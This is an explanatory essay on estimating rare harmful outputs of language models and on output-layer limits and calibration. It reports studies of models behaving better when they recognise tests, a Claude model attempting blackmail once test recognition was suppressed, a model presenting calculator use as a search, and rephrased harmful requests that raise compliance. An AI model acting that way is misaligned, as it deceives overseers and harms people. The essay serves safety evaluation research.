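A tester with log-probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact text without sampling it, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a text of 20 tokens with a probability of 50% each has a chance of about one in a million. The tester can calculate this with one run of the model over the text, but would have to sample about a million answers, on average, to see the text once.

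The probability of a harmful behavior, however, is a sum over many texts. Two sentences can name the same dangerous ingredients in a different order, and calculating the probability of one misses the other. GPT-2 can write about 10^47 different texts of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*), so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones.

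Adding up the probabilities of the harmful texts a tester has found gives a lower bound on the behavior's probability. To show that the behavior is rare, the tester needs an upper bound. One way to get one is to subtract the total probability of known safe answers from 1. This works when the model nearly always gives one of a few short answers, but long answers vary too much for a list of safe ones to cover most of the probability.

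Even the lower bound is useful, because samples often can't provide one above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual statistical interval starts at zero until a harmful answer appears in the samples. A tester with log-probabilities can write a harmful answer, feed it to the model and prove that its probability is above zero.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

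Importance sampling can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without a list of every harmful text. The tester samples from an altered model that often gives harmful answers, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is the estimate for the original model.

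Suppose a model has two harmful answers, X with a probability of 0.006% and Y with 0.004%. An altered model gives X a probability of 30% and Y 20%. Half of its answers are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. Counting harmless answers as zero, the average is 0.0001, or 0.01%, which is the correct total. But if the altered model gives X 50% and Y only one in a million, a few thousand samples will almost certainly contain no Y, and the estimate will be 0.006%, with no warning to the tester that part of the risk is missing.

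Angell and colleagues added a fixed vector to their models' internal states to make refusals less likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights, because the tester has to alter the model.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues went further by retraining the weights of the altered model until it produced the rare event. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. For events rarer than one in 10 million that depended on particular tokens appearing, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor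 of about 16 of the true probability. They chose these events because they could check the estimates, but harmful behavior is harder to define and check.

Instead of altering the model, researchers can change an output piece by piece and keep the changes that move it toward the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts methods of this kind from statistical physics. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried the approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never produced any of them.

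### Rare outputs across many prompts

Even a model that always answers a given prompt the same way can fail on a few prompts among billions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this with three small transformers with 512 hidden coordinates and up to four layers. They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often a chosen token would have the highest logit. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each method then had to estimate the rate from only 65,536 runs.

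Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for prompts that produced the token. Another split each final hidden state h into a part along one direction and a remainder, combined every part with every remainder, and counted the combinations that W would map to the token. With 65,536 states, this gives over 4 billion combinations. The method is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

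Searching for prompts gave the best estimates, and recombining hidden states also did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for prompts. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash, nobody could find a prompt that gives a particular output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the output as random.

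A failed search is dangerous in a safety test because it returns an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this often happens for the rarest tokens, while recombining hidden states tends to overestimate their probabilities. They point out that Wu and Hilton corrected their estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves through the space of hidden states in stages, was less biased, but they suggest that a method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic failures.

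These experiments covered only single tokens and greedy decoding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic requests, including attempts to get instructions for dangerous chemicals from Claude models. They measured the probability that the model would comply with each request, then predicted the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

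Their forecast assumes that the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful output shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose it is 10 for the worst of 100 requests (a probability of 0.005%) and 5 for the worst of 1,000 (0.7%). The forecast is then 2.5 for 10,000 requests (8%) and 1.25 for 100,000 (29%), so a model that looks safe on 100 requests could comply fairly often with the worst of 100,000.

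Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 requests, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful text or of a keyword within it, which takes little computation when log-probabilities are available. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%.

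A tester who can see only a model's text can estimate how often a rare behavior occurs by working in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages reach behavior that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. Using as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's token vectors, and changing that distribution changed the estimates substantially. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

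### Does the output layer make unlikely tokens too likely?

The rank limit could affect the size of small probabilities. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) start from the theorem that a model must get some log-probabilities wrong if the true ones have too high a rank. They argue that such errors give some tokens a small probability when they should have none, and that this helps explain why text improves when decoders discard unlikely tokens.

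A probability cutoff can provably remove every impossible token, meaning one whose true probability is zero, if the model's errors are small enough. Suppose a model never gives any token less than 99% of its true probability. The possible tokens then get at least 99% of the total probability, which leaves at most 1% for impossible ones. Any token above 1% must therefore be possible. But if the model sometimes gives a token only half its true probability, the cutoff has to be 50%, which would discard most possible tokens too.

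W allows a finer test of whether a token's true probability is above zero. If the network has found the best h for a context, no small change to h can improve the prediction on average, so the average row of W weighted by the model's probabilities equals the average row weighted by the true probabilities. The true distribution is unknown, but it must satisfy this condition, so a token's true probability is certainly above zero if every distribution that satisfies the condition gives that token some probability.

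In the four-token model, the average row at h = (1, 0) is (0.46, 0.12). Across all distributions with that average row, each token's probability falls in the following range.

| Token | Model's probability | Possible true probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 46% to 60% |
| B | 20% | 12% to 26% |
| C | 7% | 0% to 14% |
| D | 20% | 0% to 41% |

The model gives B and D the same probability, so no cutoff can separate them. The test can separate them because B must be possible, while D might not be. D's 20% could come entirely from the output layer's inability to lower D's probability without changing the others.

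Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues combined this test with a cutoff and tried the combination on GPT-2, using the openings of 5,000 web texts. With settings close to greedy decoding, the combination brought the generated text closer to human text at all four model sizes, by 1.8 to 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Human raters preferred it only narrowly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. With less restrictive settings, it sometimes did worse than the cutoff alone.

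The gains suggest that the output layer causes some errors in GPT-2, which has at most 1,600 hidden coordinates, but they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in larger models. The test also assumes that the network finds the best h, and Izzo's comparison of Pythia models with their training text suggests that networks often don't find it.

The cause of a small probability doesn't change the risk in a safety test. If the output layer gives a harmful token an unintended probability of 0.01%, the model still produces that token once in 10,000 draws on average, so a tester should not subtract that probability as an error. The cause does matter to the developer, who may need to change W or discard the token during decoding.

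### Temperature and truncation

Decoding settings can make the same token common or impossible. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, and one harmless token has the remaining 99.9%.

| Decoder settings | Chance of the harmful token |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | about 1 in 100 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Temperature 0.7 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 1 in 1 million |
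| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | none |
| Greedy decoding | none |

A developer who tests with a top-p of 0.95 would never see this token, but a customer who runs the model without truncation would see it once in 1,000 draws. Unlike an unargmaxable token, it is missing from the developer's samples only because the decoder truncates the distribution.

Truncation can also make a harmful text more likely. When the decoder discards 5% of the probability, it divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95. If this happens at every step of a 100-token text and none of the text's tokens are discarded, the text becomes about 170 times as likely. A bound measured with one set of decoder settings therefore doesn't hold for another, even if the new settings look safer.

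Someone with full log-probabilities can recalculate the chance of any exact text when the decoding settings change, but someone with only samples has to test again, because the samples give no information about the tokens that the decoder removed.

### Do the test prompts match real use?

Rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer more than any decoder setting. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about one in a million. For the most effective rewrite, which asked how such beliefs "can be most potently spread", it was 19%. Their 10,000 ordinary samples were far too few to confirm the lower estimate, but the difference is so large that this uncertainty doesn't matter much.

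Multiplying a measured rate by the expected number of uses is therefore risky. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes this calculation as a first approximation and notes that it ignores users who adapt to the model. People who find a prompt that produces a harmful output one time in five will use it again and share it.

OpenAI has tried to make test prompts match real ones by reusing conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced the older model's last answer with one from a new model. They used the new answers to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, and finalized the predictions before looking at the data from real use.

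OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the typical prediction of a misbehavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

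The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test system and the real one. If the two had matched, the change in prompts alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. However, the new model was similar to the old one, and users might change their requests much more after a larger advance.

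Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior. If a behavior never appeared in that many answers, the 3/n rule would put its rate below about one in 233,000. But they assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors. These assumptions raised the limit to one in 35,000, and a behavior at that rate would still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers.

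Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Does the model recognize the test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behavior came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

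A model that can recognize a test when asked may not reason about being tested while answering, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of answers in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate for the reused conversations was much closer to that of real use.

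More samples can't correct for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the blackmail rate, but the rate was 7% when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's internal representations of tests and fiction. The bound was correct for a model that could detect the test. More runs of the same test would have lowered the bound without showing what the model would do if it treated the situation as real.

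## Does the limit make a model's probabilities badly calibrated?

The limit has little effect on calibration in most tests, because these tests depend on a few likely tokens, and a model with thousands of hidden coordinates can give a few tokens almost any probabilities. The largest known calibration errors appear when developers train a model to act as an assistant, which leaves its hidden size, and therefore the limit, unchanged. The right probabilities are harder to produce when many next tokens are equally good, but even then models usually fail to learn probabilities that are well within what the rank allows.

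### What calibration measures

A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

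The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

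| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% on every question | 0 | 0.19 |
| Second | 95% on 100 questions (95 right), 55% on the other 100 (55 right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 99% on every question | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The first two models have the same calibration error, but only the second model's confidence helps identify its mistakes. If a person checks every answer with confidence below 90%, they check 100 of the second model's answers and find 45 of its 50 mistakes. With the same cutoff, they would check all of the first model's answers and none of the third's.

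A language model's confidence can mean the probability of a token, the probability of an answer in any wording, or a number that the model writes. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris", "It's" or "The". The first token "Paris" might have a probability of only 40% even if 98% of the model's full answers name Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in an answer by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the largest group's share. A model can also write "I am 90% sure", but that number is generated text and need not match either probability.

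### Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests

Many calibration tests use questions that the model can answer with one token, such as "Yes" or "B". To give four options the right probabilities relative to one another, the hidden state h has to satisfy three linear equations, one for each independent difference between their logits. With d = 4,096, that leaves 4,093 dimensions for keeping other tokens unlikely. A yes-or-no question needs only one equation.

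Measurements are consistent with this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Before assistant training, the models had calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.10.

Results from small models also suggest that the rank limit is not a major cause of poor calibration on questions that allow any short answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models (those without assistant training) with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, even on such questions. The small models were wrong more often, but they were correspondingly less confident. Small models usually have small hidden sizes, so they should have been worse calibrated if the limit had a large effect.

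### How many tokens can be equally likely?

Many contexts have more than four reasonable continuations. After "the cat sat on the", the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". Zucchet and colleagues study the simplest case, in which k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They prove that an output layer can represent every group of k tokens only if the hidden size is at least 2k, and that at this size some output matrix W can represent them all. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so "represent" means that the probabilities get as close as desired to the target values as h gets longer.

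In the version of the four-token model whose rows form a square, d is too small for every pair of tokens to get almost 50% each. A and B are neighboring corners, so an h pointing between them can give each almost 50%. A and C are opposite corners, with logits of x and −x, so they are equally likely only when both logits are zero. B and D, with logits of y and −y, then get at least half the probability between them. A and C therefore can't both have more than 25%.

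In general, k tokens can tie for the highest probability only if some hyperplane passes through all their rows in W and leaves every other row on one side. In three dimensions, with five or more tokens, at least one pair cannot tie for the highest probability, whatever W is. In four dimensions, W can be chosen so that every pair can.

One matrix that works gives token number t the row (t, t², t³, t⁴). To make tokens 2 and 5 equally likely in a vocabulary of six, set h = (140, −69, 14, −1). The logit of token t is then

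140t − 69t² + 14t³ − t⁴ = 100 − (t − 2)²(t − 5)².

The squared terms are zero for tokens 2 and 5 and positive for all the others, so the six logits are 84, 100, 96, 96, 100 and 84. Tokens 2 and 5 get 49.1% each, and doubling h raises this to 49.98%. A third equally likely token would need another squared factor, which takes two more powers of t and so two more coordinates, hence the 2 in 2k.

So a model with d = 4,096 could represent any group of up to 2,048 equally likely tokens. The very uncertain contexts that Godey and Artzi found in web text had entropies equivalent to about 150 or more equally likely tokens.

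In practice the maximum is probably well below 2,048, because even a tiny error in h breaks this construction when k is large. As k grows, the gap between the chosen tokens and the rest shrinks very quickly relative to the length of h. Zucchet and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates small errors. It uses random output rows and needs a hidden size proportional to k × log(V/k), but the proof does not give the constant. The error it tolerates, as a fraction of h's length, still shrinks roughly as 1/√k.

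### Why ambiguous contexts are harder to learn

An output layer that can represent each distribution separately may still be unable to store enough of them at once. Zucchet and colleagues treat the hidden states for many contexts as fixed random vectors, and the output layer has to memorize which k tokens can follow each context. A simple method is to add each context's hidden state to the rows of its k tokens. When the context occurs again, its hidden state matches what was added to those rows, which raises the logits of those tokens.

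The other contexts stored in the same rows cause random interference, and its variance grows in proportion to k because each context adds to k rows. The number of contexts that W can store is therefore roughly proportional to V × d / k, the number of its weights divided by k. A counting argument shows that no other W can store many more, apart from logarithmic factors. The hidden size matters here because it sets the number of weights, so this limit is separate from the 2k rule.

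Output layers trained on this task stored 7 to 15 times as many contexts as the simple method. With 128 tokens and 128 hidden coordinates, they stored about 1,030 contexts when each had four likely tokens and 385 when each had 16. Capacity fell by a factor of 2.7 when k, the number of likely tokens per context, quadrupled, compared with the factor of 4 expected under the 1/k rule.

Ambiguity also slows learning. If k tokens are equally likely to come next, each should have a probability of 1/k, so training at first raises each one's logit about 1/k as fast as it would raise the logit of a token that is certain to come next. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps. For a single context that starts with all V tokens in the vocabulary equally likely, the KL divergence from the true distribution starts at log(V/k) and at first falls by about t/k. Much later, it is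 about k/t. Reaching a divergence of 0.01 therefore takes a t of about 100 when one token is certain and about 10,000 when 100 are equally likely.

Part of this difficulty would affect any learner. Seeing each of 100 equally likely tokens at least once takes 519 examples on average.

These formulas assume that the model trains on the true probabilities. Real text shows only one next token at a time, and each example raises that token's logit and lowers the others. The logits of the k likely tokens therefore keep scattering around their common average. At a learning rate of 1, sampling adds (k − 1)/k² to their variance per unit of t, and late in training the model removes a fraction 2/k of it. The two balance at a variance of (k − 1)/(2k). The resulting KL divergence is half of that, so it never falls below

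(k − 1)/4k.

This floor is zero for one token, 0.125 for two and nearly 0.25 for many. It is proportional to the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.01 it would be a hundred times lower. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training and use more complicated update rules than the one in this calculation. The formula shows that ambiguity makes the noise worse, but it doesn't predict the size of the error in a finished model.

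### Do trained models show the same pattern?

Zucchet and colleagues first tested small transformers on an artificial language in which they knew every probability. The language used 2,000 common words from children's stories, and each word depended only on the two before it. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the models made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones. They gave too much probability to words that could not come next, so their predictions were too spread out.

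Larger networks and longer training helped about equally in clear and ambiguous contexts. Widening the vector that enters the output layer helped mainly in ambiguous contexts, as did training on the full distribution instead of sampled words. Both results fit the theory. There was no sign of the early slowdown, perhaps because even the shortest training run had passed that stage.

For natural text, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers used the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as a substitute. They compared the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions with these in 51 million contexts. To estimate how often the models had seen something similar in training, they counted how many other contexts had nearby hidden states. At the same estimated frequency, the KL divergence between the two models was larger for more ambiguous contexts. On a logarithmic scale,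 ambiguity explained up to 37% of the variation in this divergence when the researchers measured ambiguity by the entropy of the larger model's predictions, and up to 68% when they measured it by the number of tokens above a very small probability.

This is weaker evidence than the artificial language provides, because the larger model makes errors too. The frequency estimate also worked poorly for rare contexts in a check on the artificial language. Many rare contexts were still easy, because the model could copy the next token from earlier in the text. In one group where the models agreed closely, 61% of the predicted tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same text, compared with 11% elsewhere.

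The OLMo comparison also can't separate the effect of hidden size from that of the model's other parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version was closer to the largest model overall, but it improved most on common, unambiguous contexts. Izzo also found that freely fitted hidden states matched training text better than trained Pythia models did. Together, these results suggest that learning usually limits accuracy before rank does.

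### Which distributions can a prompt produce?

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, chose a target distribution and searched for a prompt that would make a model produce it, without changing the model. In the most flexible version, the prompt was five vectors that could take any values, including ones that matched no real token. They tested GPT-2, Falcon-7B and two Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

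The models came close to matching random target distributions with very low or very high entropy. They did worst at intermediate entropies, where their output was more spread out than the target. Among targets with the same entropy, those with one or a few dominant tokens were easier to match. Distributions produced by a language model, even a different one, were the easiest. Shuffling the probabilities among the tokens made these targets harder, but they usually remained easier than random ones.

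The rank limit could explain this pattern. A very certain prediction requires getting only one token right, and a nearly uniform one does not favor any token. A random target in between can require particular probabilities for thousands of unrelated tokens, more than the coordinates of h can specify. Untrained models showed the same pattern, so training did not cause it.

Wang and colleagues suspect either the transformer design or the softmax, but leave the cause open. The search may also have failed in some cases, since its results depended on where it started. Searching for the best h directly, without a prompt, would show whether the output layer is responsible. Natural text rarely requires a random distribution over thousands of unrelated tokens, so we can learn little about calibration in normal use from the hardest targets.

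### How models adjust their confidence

Models can also lower their confidence without changing their preferred answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last layer that do this. A neuron is a unit that adds a variable amount of a fixed vector to the model's internal state. The vectors of these "entropy neurons" are long and lie almost entirely in the dark space, so they have little direct effect on the output. But they make the state longer, and the final normalization then shrinks all its other coordinates.

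Suppose the four-token model has a third coordinate to which W gives zero weight, and normalization sets the length of h to 1. The state (1, 0, 0) already has length 1, so the logits are (1, 0, −1, 0) and A has a probability of 53%. If a neuron adds 1.73 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 2, and normalization scales the state to (0.5, 0, 0.87). The logits are now (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). A falls to 39%, B and D rise to 23.5% each, and C rises to 14%. The ranking stays the same, and the probabilities are those the original logits would give at a temperature of 2.

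To check this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity. They measured the effect on the model's error twice, once with normalization working as usual and once with its scale held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in six other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B.

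One neuron in GPT-2 slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. Researchers gave the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average activity in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more certain that the repetition would continue.

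A second group of neurons, which the team studied mainly in Pythia-410M, moves the model's predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. When the model is uncertain, its predictions come closer to these frequencies. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons change the logits directly.

The entropy neurons also suggest that rank is not especially scarce in GPT-2 Small. Its output layer has 768 singular directions, and the last dozen or so have almost no direct effect on the logits. Training could have used these directions to distinguish more tokens, but the model uses them to control its confidence. A tester can see these adjustments in the log-probabilities but not in greedy answers.

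### How assistant training affects calibration

Assistant training usually makes models more accurate and more overconfident. This table gives Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results for each base model and for its assistant version in its normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
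| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The assistant version of Gemma 3 4B has about the same calibration error as a model that is certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. Rank can't explain the increase in error after assistant training, because the training doesn't change a model's hidden size or vocabulary. The model is also too confident, whereas ambiguity in the artificial language made predictions too spread out. On average, assistant training added 0.13 to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.03.

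Asking the assistants to write down their confidence did not help. When they rated each of the four options separately as a percentage, their calibration errors were between 0.41 and 0.71. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that writes 90% for every option has an error of 0.65.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user offered the same answer. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave their confidence as a percentage and 27 when they used phrases such as "very high". Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improved calibration without retraining.

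Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are better calibrated. If a base model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most likely answer would reduce its training loss. Training should remove this error, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has no such effect. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities is right 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favors a model that puts all its probability on the first answer.

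Nakkiran and colleagues found this difference among three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly overconfident. Written reasoning also worsened calibration on math problems, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned. On school math problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

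Newer training methods have the same problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on math problems for every model in its initial comparison, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that such training improved accuracy more than imitating examples did, but left models overconfident. It attributes this to the models giving their final choice a very high probability in nearly every sampled answer, which left no better-calibrated answers to reward.

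Assistant training can also make a model's confidence depend more on a question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the base version. A good calibration score for one wording may therefore not hold for another.

Developers seldom publish the figures that would show whether their current models have these problems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did describe how assistant training affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

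### What a good calibration score shows about safety

Good calibration helps people decide when to rely on a model. An automated agent can stop and ask for help when its confidence is low, but this is only useful if it tends to have low confidence when it makes mistakes. Calibration also matters for models that grade safety tests. If a well-calibrated grader gives each of 1,000 answers a 10% chance of being harmful, about 100 of them will be harmful, so a tester can estimate the total without reading every answer. With an overconfident grader, this estimate could be far off.

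A calibration score measures whether confidence matches correctness, and a correct answer can still be dangerous. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon and is 95% confident in them may be perfectly calibrated. The score also applies only to the kind of question in the test. Good calibration on exam questions doesn't show that a model's confidence is reliable when it writes code or advises a patient.

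Rare failures barely affect the calibration error because it is an average. If a tester checks 100,000 actions and the model is completely confident in ten disastrous mistakes, those ten can add at most 0.0001 to the error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that standard calibration measures will miss actions that a model takes with very low probability. They also recommend checking confidence throughout a model's reasoning, because an overconfident early step can lead to a wrong result, and testing the final answer can't show which step caused it.
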